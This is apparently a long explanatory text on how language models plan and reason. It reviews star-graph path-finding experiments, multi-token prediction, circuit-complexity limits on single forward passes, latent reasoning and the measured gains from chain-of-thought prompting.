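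Overfitting was another cause. Even the smallest graphs, with nine nodes and 100 possible labels, allow more than 10¹⁸ different puzzles, so a training set almost never contains the same graph with two different goals. A network can therefore learn accidental links between labels and answers. Frydenlund added copies of each graph with other goals. Some transformers with a separate encoder, which lets every part of the prompt draw on every other part, then learned the shuffled task under teacher forcing, in up to 5 of 11 trials with three paths. Transformers of the kind used in chatbots still never learned it, although Frydenlund proved that they can represent a solution.

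In a sequel, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) generated new graphs throughout training, which prevents overfitting to a fixed set. Standard training still failed on nine-node graphs, but the kind of network used in chatbots learned the task once some of the revealed answer tokens were missing or wrong, a common way of adding noise to training data. In the small example, hiding the 7 prevents the network from copying the edge 7→1. It can still find the 1 by stepping back from 8, which is also the first half of finding the 7, so learning the easier step helps it learn the harder one. Frydenlund concludes that the broad case against next-token training is "unfounded, or at least extremely limited", but success became rarer as the graphs grew.

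Papers disagree partly because they use different data. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) notes that two alternative training methods scored worse with the original fixed set of 200,000 graphs than in studies that generated new graphs for every batch.

More surprisingly, ordinary next-token training can succeed when the network has memorised the graph. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) used one huge star graph and never put it in the prompt. They trained the network on every edge, in both directions, and on the full paths to some of the end points. It could then write out the paths to end points whose full paths it had never seen. This worked on massive graphs, even though the task still required the right first node and the copying trick was still available. They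 suggest that the network had arranged its representations of the nodes so that nodes on the same path lay close together, even if they had never appeared side by side. Finding the first node then takes one comparison instead of a long chain of look-ups. Why training produces this arrangement is still partly unexplained, and the evidence comes from artificial graphs. But it suggests that the original failure has much to do with relations that are new in each prompt, and less with knowledge a model has had time to absorb.

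### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction is a milder change than hiding the answer. The true earlier tokens stay visible, but at each position the network predicts the token after next as well as the next one, and perhaps several more. Each prediction comes from its own output layer, or head. In the small example, a network at the start node has to predict both 7 and 1. The 7 is not yet in its input, so it cannot get the 1 by copying an edge. After training, the model can run without the extra heads and write one token at a time as usual.

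*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared next-token and multi-token prediction on star graphs with two paths of five nodes. Next-token training stayed at 50 percent regardless of the amount of data. Predicting one extra token raised the score to 100 percent with half a million examples.

They also tried two less artificial puzzles. In 3-SAT, the model has to choose true or false for each of seven variables so that a formula with 45 clauses holds. In Countdown, it has to combine given numbers to reach a target, for example making 19 from 11, 14, 40 and 97. The solution is (97 − 40) / (14 − 11), and a wrong first step can put the target out of reach. The percentages of correct answers were:

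| Tokens predicted at each position | 3-SAT | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard) | 10.40 | 60.27 |
| 2 | 28.17 | 60.36 |
| 3 | 69.50 | 63.20 |
| 5 | 82.83 | 62.75 |
| 7 | 87.47 | 64.93 |

The gain is very large on 3-SAT but less than five points on Countdown, where next-token training had already taught the model to solve most of the problems. So looking ahead is evidently not the main bottleneck in every task that seems to need planning.

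To explain the star-graph result, Huang and colleagues analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on paths of only three nodes: the start, a middle node and the goal. The prompt ends with the goal followed by the start, and the network must then produce the middle node. The first layer copies the goal from the previous position. The second layer finds the goal in the list of edges and outputs the node just before it.

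The extra head teaches the first move directly. Its target is the goal, which always sits one position back, and its training signal reaches the first layer without passing through the second. Once the first layer works, the second has a simple matching problem to learn. Under next-token training, the first layer gets its signal only through the second, which at first has learned nothing and averages over all positions. The middle node appears somewhere in the list of edges but never in the position that holds the goal, so the initial updates provably turn the first layer away from the goal, the opposite of what the solution needs.

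The proof covers a very small network with some of its weights fixed, but a standard eight-layer transformer behaved similarly on graphs with five paths. After next-token training, it scored 97 percent on the training graphs and 20 percent on new ones, and it attended mainly to the start node when choosing the first step. When trained to predict three tokens at once, it scored 100 percent on both and attended mainly to the goal.

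Huang and colleagues tested whether multi-token prediction helps only by blocking the copying trick. They used binary trees, where every node before the end branches, so copying an edge never determines the next step. Next-token training improved with more data and larger networks, which it had not done on star graphs. Multi-token training still did better in most settings, especially with little data or a small network.

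Other studies suggest the remedy is less dependable. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that multi-token models with four heads failed on star graphs with five paths of length five, while a model that learned to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear solved them all. But *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) reports that GPT-2 Large solved graphs of various sizes with another look-ahead method. The networks and training set-ups differed, so it is hard to say which difference explains the results.

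Training a model to predict several tokens ahead can also teach it connections that do not exist. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny linear model on two routes, A→C→E and B→D→E. Two-token training strengthened the step from A to D, which never occurs in the data, because C and D both lead to E. The researchers reduced such false shortcuts by also training the model's predicted internal states to match the states it later reaches. They also cite earlier work on Manhattan taxi rides in which models trained on next-token prediction predicted the next step almost perfectly but still produced invalid routes.

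### Originality in open-ended tasks

All these puzzles have a right answer, whereas someone who asks for a new research idea wants one that makes sense, that nobody has written before, and that differs from previous suggestions. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built toy versions of this problem and scored each model by the share of its outputs that were valid, absent from the training data and different from one another.

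One of their four tasks imitates a pun such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but the writer has to think of it first, because it connects the spies to the shoes. In the toy version, a hidden graph links each parent to its children, and the model must write two children followed by the parent they share. The sensible method is to pick a parent and then two of its children. But under teacher forcing, the model is given both children before it predicts the parent, so it learns to infer the parent from them and never learns to choose one in advance. It then has to learn pair by pair which children go together. With 100 parents and 50 children each, the sensible method requires learning about 5,000 facts, and the pairwise method about 250,000.

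In another task, the model had to find new triangles in a memorised graph. In the remaining two, it had to produce a shuffled list of edges that would form a circle or a line when put in order. Reversing the answer does not help with these three tasks, because they are not easy in any order.

Adding teacherless training to the usual objective raised the scores of Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion weights, on all four tasks, and by a factor of nearly five on the two that drew on a memorised graph. Most of the failures under next-token training were copies of training examples, which gives some experimental support, in this narrow setting, to the charge that next-token predictors repeat what they have read. The model trained this way did not always copy, though, and the researchers expect the gap between the two training methods to shrink as the training data grows.

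The same paper also tested putting a random string in front of each training example and giving the model new random strings at test time. Unexpectedly, the outputs were varied and often original even when the model always chose its most likely token. This method worked at least as well as ordinary random sampling in most of the tests. The reason is not known, but one suggestion is that a random string lets the model settle on one idea at the outset, so it does not have to keep many ideas open at every token.

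The benefits of multi-token training were weaker in other experiments. Small transformers gained little or nothing from teacherless training. With multi-token training, larger GPT-2 models produced slightly more varied news summaries of the same quality on one dataset, but on another the difference was not always visible. Nagarajan and colleagues also stress that their tasks, such as finding a new triangle in a known graph, test only a few of the skills that creative work needs.

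### From toy tasks to large models

The networks in these studies are tiny by current standards. Huang and colleagues used between about 5 and 85 million weights in their main comparisons, and even Gemma is a small language model. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that they tested nothing as large as Llama 2 and do not know whether the failure affects ordinary text. Their result refutes the general claim that enough examples and a low training loss guarantee an accurate next-token predictor, but it gives no estimate of how often large models run into the problem.

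The structure of the task probably matters more than the size of the network. In a star graph, only one token depends on the plan, and the model can copy the rest. In the binary trees, every choice depended on the plan, and next-token training made progress. Ordinary text seems closer to the trees in this respect, and the rhyming couplet in the previous section is evidence that a large model can learn to plan a line. Next-token training should have trouble mainly where an early choice decides everything and each later step follows easily from the one before. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest plot twists. If a story's ending reveals that a friend's betrayal was a double agent's ruse, the author must have known this when writing the betrayal. A model trained on the story in order can predict the explanation from the earlier events, and may never learn to prepare for it. They did not test this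 conjecture.

Developers of large models have adopted multi-token prediction. Huang and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model from 2024, along with Qwen3-Next, Nemotron 3 and MiMo-V2-Flash. The extra predictions also speed up generation, so their adoption does not show that next-token training had left those models unable to plan. "Next-token prediction" no longer describes exactly how such models learn, but they are still trained to predict text under teacher forcing. Such a small change to the objective can repair the star-graph failure, which counts against treating that failure as proof that text prediction is a dead end.

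The task also requires the model to give the first node of its answer immediately, without first writing a chain of thought, which users of current models routinely allow. GPT-2 Large solved more than 99 percent of the same graphs when it could write the path backwards from the goal, so a model that first wrote out the reversed path as a chain of thought would have little left to plan. It is obvious what the chain of thought should contain for a graph, but Bachmann and Nagarajan doubt that it is obvious for a story.

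## Why written steps let a model compute more

Writing out intermediate steps also makes problems other than star graphs easier for a model. A model that must answer immediately can do only a limited number of sequential operations, and each token it writes before answering lets it do more.

### A fixed number of layers

Each layer of a transformer does one round of computation, in which attention gathers information from earlier tokens and a small network then processes the result at each position. The layer handles all positions at the same time, using only the output of the layer below. In a model with 80 layers, a result can therefore depend on at most 80 rounds in a row. A longer prompt gives the model more positions to process in parallel but doesn't add rounds.

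Some problems seem to need more rounds as they get longer. Suppose that five objects start in the order A B C D E, and a list of instructions swaps two positions at a time:

| Positions to swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 4 | B D C A E |
| 3 and 5 | B D E A C |
| 1 and 4 | A D E B C |

A person who writes down the new order after each swap can get through a million swaps, because each step requires only the last line and the next instruction. A model can do the same. Five objects have 120 possible orders and ten possible swaps, so each step amounts to looking up one of 1,200 entries in a table.

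Without writing, the model has to work out the final order within its layers. It could merge the swaps in pairs instead of taking them one at a time. One round would combine the first and second swaps into a single rearrangement, the third and fourth into another, and so on, and the next round would merge those rearrangements in the same way. This takes ten rounds for 1,024 swaps and twenty for about a million. The number of rounds grows slowly, but the number of layers is fixed, so a long enough list will need more rounds than the layers can perform.

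A faster method than pairwise merging might exist. With two objects, the final order depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, so a network could in principle count all the swaps at once. For five objects, nobody knows a method that works in a fixed number of rounds. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that if one exists, every problem solvable in a slowly growing number of rounds, like the number pairwise merging needs, can also be solved in a fixed number. Most complexity theorists doubt that this is possible.

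### Shallow circuits and ordinary programs

Theorists make these limits precise by comparing transformers with circuits. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey the results in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, where a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow as a polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³. TC0 includes sorting and the multiplication of whole numbers, so a fixed number of layers does not in principle rule out the long multiplications discussed earlier.

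The class P contains every problem that an ordinary program can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the input. Finding a route through a network and solving a system of linear equations are both in P. Everything in TC0 is also in P.

A transformer that answers without writing intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC0. The proof replaces each operation in the network with a small circuit. Attention averages numbers from every position, and a circuit with majority gates can add that many numbers at a fixed depth. The network has a fixed number of layers, so the total depth is also fixed. The proof assumes "log precision", meaning the number of bits in each value grows with the logarithm of the input length. For a million tokens that is about 20 bits, enough to specify one position in the text.

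The table shows what changes when the model writes tokens before its answer. Some of the proofs replace softmax attention with averaging hard attention, which splits its weight equally among the tokens with the highest score and gives the others none.

| Tokens written, for an input of length n | Problems the model can solve | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Softmax or averaging hard attention, log precision |
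| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 | Softmax attention, log precision |
| About n | Five-object tracking and more, but nothing that needs much more than n² time | Averaging hard attention, log precision |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly P | Averaging hard attention, log precision |
| No limit | Anything a computer can compute | Softmax attention with log precision, or averaging hard attention with unlimited precision |

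A short chain adds little because a circuit can test every possible chain in parallel. Suppose the input has a million tokens, the chain has 20 tokens that are each 0 or 1, and the model always picks its most likely token. Only about a million such chains exist. For each one, the circuit can check whether the model would have written each token after the ones before it. Only one chain passes, and the circuit uses the answer from that chain. This circuit needs many more gates, but its depth still does not grow with the input.

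Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved the result about P. Half of the result is an upper bound on what the model can compute. An ordinary computer can run the model in time that grows roughly with the square of the total number of tokens, so a model that writes a chain of polynomial length can solve only problems in P. If no ordinary program can factor large numbers in polynomial time, such a model can't factor them either.

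A polynomial number of steps can also be very large. Merrill and Sabharwal's method for deciding whether one point in a network leads to another takes on the order of n² tokens for an input of n tokens, or about 100 million for a network that takes 10,000 tokens to describe. They think fewer may be enough, but they accept that a polynomial number of forward passes through a large model is probably impractical.

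*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a transformer can evaluate a circuit by writing the output of one gate per token, so a circuit with T gates takes about T tokens. The model computes each output from the ones it has already written. The proof holds even if every number in the network has a fixed number of bits, but it allows a different network for each input length.

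They also trained small transformers on four tasks. One was addition modulo a fixed number, which a network can do in parallel. The others were combining rearrangements, squaring a number repeatedly and evaluating a circuit, which all seem to need many steps in a row. On these three, transformers that answered immediately needed many layers or failed, while those that wrote out the steps succeeded with only a few layers.

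### How tokens can record a computer's memory

The other half of the result about P shows that a transformer can carry out any program if it writes enough tokens. The proof uses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape of cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that is always on one cell. At each step, a fixed rule uses the machine's current state and the symbol under the head to determine the new state, the symbol to write and the direction to move the head.

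Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer writes one token per machine step. It never writes out the whole tape. Each token records only the new state, the symbol written and the head's move, and the model reconstructs the rest when it needs it. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, illustrate a similar construction with a machine that changes "ab" to "cb". On the input "aab", such a machine could run as follows:

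| Step | Cell | Symbol read | Token written (new state, symbol, move) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | a | saw a, a, right |
| 2 | 2 | a | saw a, a, right |
| 3 | 3 | b | replace, b, left |
| 4 | 2 | a | finished, c, stay |

The tape now reads "acb". Before writing the fourth token, the model has to find out what is in the cell under the head:

1. It adds up the earlier moves. Right, right and left put the head on cell 2.
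2. It finds the most recent step at which the head was on cell 2, which is step 2.
3. It reads the symbol written at that step, an "a". If the head had never been there, the model would read the original input.

It then follows the rule for the state "replace", which is to write "c" and stop. Attention can do both the adding, as an average over earlier tokens, and the looking up. The same few layers are enough for every step, however long the program runs.

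Real models use softmax attention and usually round their numbers to 16 bits, so a construction that depends on exact look-ups might fail in them. Brösamle and Eckstein proved that the simulation still works under these conditions if the network's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the context length. They calculate that a common 16-bit format is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens, whereas rounding can break the earlier constructions at short lengths even with 32 bits. They know of only one proof that a softmax network of fixed size can simulate every Turing machine, and that method needs exponentially many tokens.

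They also analysed models that stop from time to time, write a summary and continue from the summary alone. The context then has to hold only as much as the machine's tape does, rather than a record of every step. This matters for long calculations because a program can run for billions of steps while using little memory.

### Conditions on the results

Writing out steps adds power to a log-precision transformer only if TC0 is smaller than P, which Kolaitis and Sengupta listed as an open question in August 2026. If the two classes are equal, then for every problem in P, some network with a fixed number of layers could in principle solve it without written steps. The five-object example needs a stronger conjecture, that TC0 does not contain everything solvable in a slowly growing number of rounds. That conjecture was still unproved in October 2026, when Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson assumed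 it in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*.

One version of the result does not depend on a conjecture. Li and colleagues showed that if a transformer stores each number in a fixed number of bits and answers immediately, it can solve only problems in AC0, which is TC0 without majority gates. Mathematicians proved decades ago that AC0 circuits cannot take a majority vote over a long input. These circuits also cannot track five objects. But a fixed number of bits also prevents a transformer from spreading its attention evenly over a very long text, so this version describes a rather limited network.

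All these results concern a single network and inputs of unlimited length. For any given length, a large enough network can solve the problem in one pass, even if only by storing a table of answers. Experiments, rather than these theorems, are therefore needed to find out how many swaps a particular commercial model can track without writing out steps.

### Learning to take the steps

Even if some setting of the weights can carry out a procedure, training may not find it. In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023), Eran Malach proved that even very simple next-token predictors, with no deep network, can learn to approximate any function that a Turing machine computes efficiently, provided the training texts include suitable intermediate steps. Teacher forcing then helps because each token of a worked solution is easy to predict from the tokens before it, and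 the model can learn the steps separately.

The condition is demanding because somebody has to know a procedure and write out examples of it, and finding the procedure is usually the hard part of a new problem.

In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved that a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent learns to track a state through a series of actions by writing the state after each one. Their result covers rearrangements of five objects, and is the first proof that training can teach a transformer a problem thought to lie outside TC0.

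How well the network handles chains longer than those it trained on depends on the actions. On a clock face with six hours, exactly one turn leads from any hour to any other. In cases like this, a network trained on short chains can handle much longer ones. But many different rearrangements of five objects move an object from position 2 to position 4. These extra possibilities draw the network's attention away from the relevant instruction, so it can only handle chains a constant factor longer than those in training.

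Training on the network's own output can overcome this limit. The network solves problems somewhat longer than those it has learned to solve, trains on its written solutions, and repeats the process. The proof shows that each round can double the length of the problems it can solve. In experiments with five objects, the network reached the performance of the clock-like case after several rounds.

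Brösamle and Eckstein found a more practical limit when they trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by writing out a systematic trial-and-error search. Models that regularly summarised their progress reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size that kept the entire search in one chain failed once the chain became long enough. Larger models coped better with long chains, but raising the precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference. In theory, a chain of thought can be as long as the problem requires, but a trained model has to read the chain back accurately, which gets harder as the chain grows.

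Altabaa and colleagues tested how well seven theories of the single forward pass predict what transformers learn. They used 19 tasks, including counting, looking up items in a list, adding binary numbers and finding paths through graphs. Predictions that a task would be hard were much more reliable than predictions that it would be easy. TC0 contains 17 of the tasks, yet a four-layer transformer trained on up to 65,536 examples learned only eight of them at every length tested. It learned neither of the two tasks thought to lie outside TC0.

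Parity, deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, is in TC0, so a solution exists in principle, but training failed to find it. With strings of only eight bits and the largest training set, the networks got between 49.7 and 59.1 percent of their own training examples right, where guessing gives 50 percent. In another task, the network had to say whether two points in a graph were connected directly. It could not learn this from the final answer alone, but it succeeded when training also gave it feedback on every edge.

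The researchers also gave the tasks to five large language models with written reasoning turned off. The models reliably solved only two of the 17 tasks that could be posed to them. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5 solved most versions of the tasks at every length tested, but it still had trouble with binary addition and some tasks with nested brackets.

In these results, models that answer at once fail at many problems well inside TC0, so the fixed-depth limit in the theorems cannot be the only reason that written steps help. Written steps also split a problem into pieces that are easier to learn and to carry out.

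### What models can do without writing

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used star graphs to measure how many steps ahead a model can plan in a single pass. They asked only for the first node on the path to the goal, so copying along the edges didn't help. They trained each model on paths of a single length. A model passed at a given depth if it did detectably better than chance, even by a small margin.

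| Model | Greatest depth reached without writing |
|---|---|
| Small transformer, 8 layers, trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, given worked examples in the prompt | 7 steps |

The small transformer has 1.6 million weights and GPT-4o is vastly larger, yet they differ by only two steps in how far ahead they can plan. Larger models were much better at handling graphs with many branches, but not much better at planning further ahead. Models trained to write out the path backwards from the goal solved graphs that needed twenty steps, the most tested, after only 20 training updates.

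The result also explains part of the earlier failure on star graphs. The shortest paths Bachmann and Nagarajan tested had four nodes after the start, just beyond what a small transformer could learn here.

The evidence in *The Depth Ceiling* points to a limit on learning rather than one set by the number of layers. Giving the small transformer more layers did not help. Language models trained directly on paths of six, seven or eight steps never did better than chance, but models trained on shorter paths could do better than chance on paths of up to eight steps. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to look at least 15 steps ahead in one pass because their training mixed easy graphs with hard ones. The networks have enough layers for the computation but have trouble learning it when training gives them only the final answer.

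Star graphs are artificial, and GPT-5.4's limit may be higher than seven because the researchers could not fine-tune it. Ward, Gould and Woodruff took a broader approach in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which extends earlier measurements by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other areas, without letting the models write any reasoning before the answer. A model's time horizon is how long people typically take to answer questions that the model gets right half the time.

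GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes. The horizon has doubled roughly every 373 days (95 percent confidence interval: 167 to 691 days). If the trend continues, it will reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. The evaluation group METR had found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks where models may write out their reasoning. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues attribute most of the progress since then to written reasoning.

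A question that takes a person three minutes may require less sequential thought from a model, because the model may remember something the person would have to work out, or do in parallel what the person does in order. The benchmarks include some factual questions. The human times are also uncertain, because for many benchmarks the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 estimate them. As a second measure, they counted the fewest tokens that o3-mini, an older reasoning model, needed to solve each question. With no written reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of answering questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens. Therefore, even if one model needs a long chain of thought to solve a question, a more capable model may not.

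### Reasoning without words

The tokens in the Turing machine proof are codes for states and symbols, so the theoretical gain from writing does not depend on using English. Researchers have also built models that add steps without writing any tokens. Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought") feeds the vector from the network's last layer back in as the next input, in place of a word. A looped transformer passes the whole text through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Both methods let the model perform more operations in sequence than a single pass through its layers allows.

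*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares these methods with written steps. In the swapping problem, merging 1,024 swaps in pairs takes 1,023 merges, arranged in ten rounds. A chain of thought that records one merge per token needs about 1,023 tokens. A looped transformer needs only ten loops, because a hidden vector can hold many results at once and each loop can do a full round of merges. In general, the number of written tokens in the paper's construction grows with the total number of operations, while the number of loops grows only with the longest sequence of operations that depend on one another.

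The hidden methods are faster, but the hidden-vector networks in the construction get larger as the problem grows, and a looped transformer processes the entire text again in every loop. Written steps also let a model run algorithms that depend on chance, because a language model normally samples its tokens. Xu and Sato proved, under standard assumptions about what is hard to compute, that this lets a chain of thought estimate the number of solutions to certain problems when hidden-vector methods that make no random choices cannot.

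A model can also combine written and hidden steps. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, constructed a looped transformer that runs several steps of a program internally before writing each token. With 10 loops per token, it writes a tenth as many tokens and needs a tenth as much context as the version without loops. They describe written and hidden reasoning as "two placements of the same general-purpose computation". Their proof assumes that the model's memory already contains the input, conveniently arranged, and they did not train such a model.

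Zhou and Lu suspect that training a model to do some steps in hidden vectors would be difficult. If the text shows only every tenth step, next-token prediction provides no direct target for the nine in between. The star-graph experiments support this concern. Models learned twenty written steps almost immediately but could discover only a few hidden steps from final answers. English may therefore matter more for learning than for computing. People have already written a vast number of worked solutions, and no comparable collection exists in hidden vectors.

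## What chain-of-thought prompting gains, and whether the steps do the work

Early large language models were trained on many worked solutions but usually answered questions immediately. Chain-of-thought prompting got them to write out the steps by placing a solved problem, with its working, before the new question. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a solved problem about tennis balls (Roger has 5 and buys 2 cans of 3) and a new question about apples (a cafeteria has 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more).

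| | Prompt without steps | Prompt with steps |
|---|---|---|
| Solution shown for the tennis balls | 11 | 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11 |
| Model's reply about the apples | 27 | 23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9 |

The right answer is 9. Nothing about the model changed between the two columns, only the example in its prompt.

Wei and colleagues wrote eight such examples by hand and tried them on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems. The benefit depended heavily on size. These are the percentages of correct answers for GPT-3 and for PaLM, a family of Google models:

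| Model (number of weights) | Without steps | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM (8 billion) | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM (62 billion) | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 15.6 | 46.9 |

Small models wrote fluent chains that made no sense. Easy problems left little room for improvement, and the largest PaLM scored 94.1 percent on single-operation problems with or without chain-of-thought prompting. The researchers also read 50 chains in which another Google model, LaMDA, reached a correct answer, and found sound reasoning in 48 of them. Of 50 chains that ended in a wrong answer, a little under half contained only a minor slip, such as an arithmetic error or a missing step.

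### Scratchpads and a single sentence

Hobbyists had found the technique earlier. The writer Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* records that in 2020, users of the forum 4chan had GPT-3 work through arithmetic step by step in a scene with a character from a visual novel.

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write out their working in a "scratchpad". For 29 + 57, the training text shows 9 + 7 giving 6 with 1 carried, then 2 + 5 + 1 giving 8, and finally the answer, 86. The models practised on numbers of up to eight digits. Even the largest model in this test, with a billion weights, failed to learn addition without the scratchpad. Models above a certain size learned it with the scratchpad, and larger ones did better at adding nine- and ten-digit numbers, which they had never practised.

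After fine-tuning, the scratchpad also raised a much larger model's score at predicting the output of short artificial Python programs from 20 to 41.5 percent. But when the training data was only 374 human-written programming tasks, the model got 5 percent right with a scratchpad, compared with 10 percent without one. A few hundred tasks were too few to teach it to write out a program's state line by line.

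Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the worked examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then prompted it again for a final answer. A version of GPT-3 improved from 17.7 to 78.7 percent accuracy on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on GSM8K. Prompts with eight worked examples still did better, at 93.0 and 48.7 percent. "Let's think step by step" contains no information about arithmetic, so the improvement must have come from an ability already in the model's weights.

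Some of the other gains in that study look larger than they were. One task asks whether a coin is still heads up after four people have each flipped it or left it alone. The score rose from 12.8 to 91.4 percent, but rewording the request for a direct answer was enough to raise the baseline to 53.8 percent, about what guessing would get. The arithmetic gains hardly changed with the wording. On a test of common sense, the famous sentence lowered the score slightly.

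### Connecting facts that never appear together

The previous section explained why written steps help by pointing to the limits of a single forward pass. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, offer an explanation based on the training data instead. Wikipedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but pages about countries rarely mention the capital's climate. A model asked about the climate of France's capital may therefore do better if it first writes that the capital is Paris, because its training data includes plenty of text about the climate of Paris.

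Some invented figures show what goes wrong without the middle step. Suppose that books about trees report acidic soil in 90 percent of pine woods, and books about berries report blueberries on 80 percent of acidic sites and 10 percent of other sites. No book mentions pines and blueberries together. If soil is all that matters, the chance of finding blueberries in a pine wood is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

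If 30 percent of all sites are acidic, blueberries grow on 31 percent of sites overall. A model that has never seen pines and blueberries together tends to give an estimate near that 31 percent if it answers immediately. If it first writes down the soil type, it will write "acidic" nine times in ten and then predict blueberries with probability 0.8. Its estimate averages 0.73 over many attempts.

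Prystawski and colleagues proved a version of this for variables arranged in a line, where the training data contain only neighbouring pairs. They also tested it in artificial worlds of 100 yes-or-no variables, some of which influenced others. For each world, they trained a small transformer only on clusters of related variables, in which 25 strongly related pairs never appeared together. Its estimates for these pairs were much more accurate when it first wrote down the values of other variables. The model chose those variables itself, and in 70 percent of cases they were enough to account for all of one paired variable's influence on the other. Writing down irrelevant variables did not help.

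The benefit depended on how the training data was arranged. Written steps added almost nothing when each sample showed nearly every variable. They also helped little when the clusters grouped variables that did not influence each other, because the model had then learned no reliable links to chain together. For pairs it had often seen together, the model answered almost perfectly without steps. When the network learned from local clusters and wrote out its steps, it needed less than a third of the training it needed to answer equally well without steps after learning from complete samples.

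Models can also use a fact more easily when it is written in their context than when it is stored in their weights. *Whirlwind Tour of Chain of Thought Literature Relevant to Automating Alignment Research* (sevdeawesome, 2024) describes experiments that trained models on a sentence saying that an invented person directed a certain film. The models could then say who the person was, but not who had directed the film. With the same sentence in the prompt, they could answer both questions.

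This gives a model a limited way to produce new statements. It can get the answer about blueberries in pine woods right even if nobody has ever written about the subject. But it needs text that covers each link, and it has to pick the right links. Meeting those two requirements is often the hard part of a research problem.

### Where written steps help

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, gathered 1,218 comparisons between step-by-step and direct answers from 110 papers. On average, the steps added 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. In all other categories together, the average was 56.8 with the steps and 56.1 without them.

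The researchers call a problem "symbolic" if it translates naturally into an agreed formal system, such as arithmetic or a programming language. A riddle about where on a river an upright cup would fill with water is not symbolic in this sense. The researchers' own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets gave similar results. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, as much as 95 percent of the total gain from chain-of-thought prompting came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output.

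They also separated planning a solution from carrying it out. A model first translated a problem into formal statements. It then stated the answer at once, worked through the statements in writing, or handed them to an outside solver. Working through the statements gave better results than answering at once, and the solver gave the best results, so most of the benefit came from carrying out the plan accurately.

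Written steps brought no overall improvement on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several separate facts. This result fits poorly with the account based on local data. Perhaps the models of 2024 could already combine familiar facts in a single pass, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with Dallas, Texas and Austin. Also, most of these datasets ask for a short or multiple-choice answer, so their results are weak evidence of whether written steps would help someone design an experiment.

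### The instruction and the reasoning

All of this concerns models that had to be asked for their steps. Developers have since trained models on so many worked solutions that the models write out steps without being asked. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) questions whether models specialised for reasoning still benefit from chain-of-thought prompting, and *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that the traditional worked examples in prompts are largely ineffective for current open models. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), chain of thought also now works in smaller models than it once did, partly because developers fine-tune them for it.

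In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), Wharton School researchers measured how much it still helps to ask a model to think step by step. They put graduate-level science questions to each model 25 times. The instruction raised the average scores of two OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, by about three points and lowered the average score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash by about as much. Replies took 20 to 80 percent longer. OpenAI tells users of reasoning models to leave the phrase out, according to The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says*. For GPT-5.5, it recommends describing the desired outcome and avoiding step-by-step guidance unless the exact path matters.

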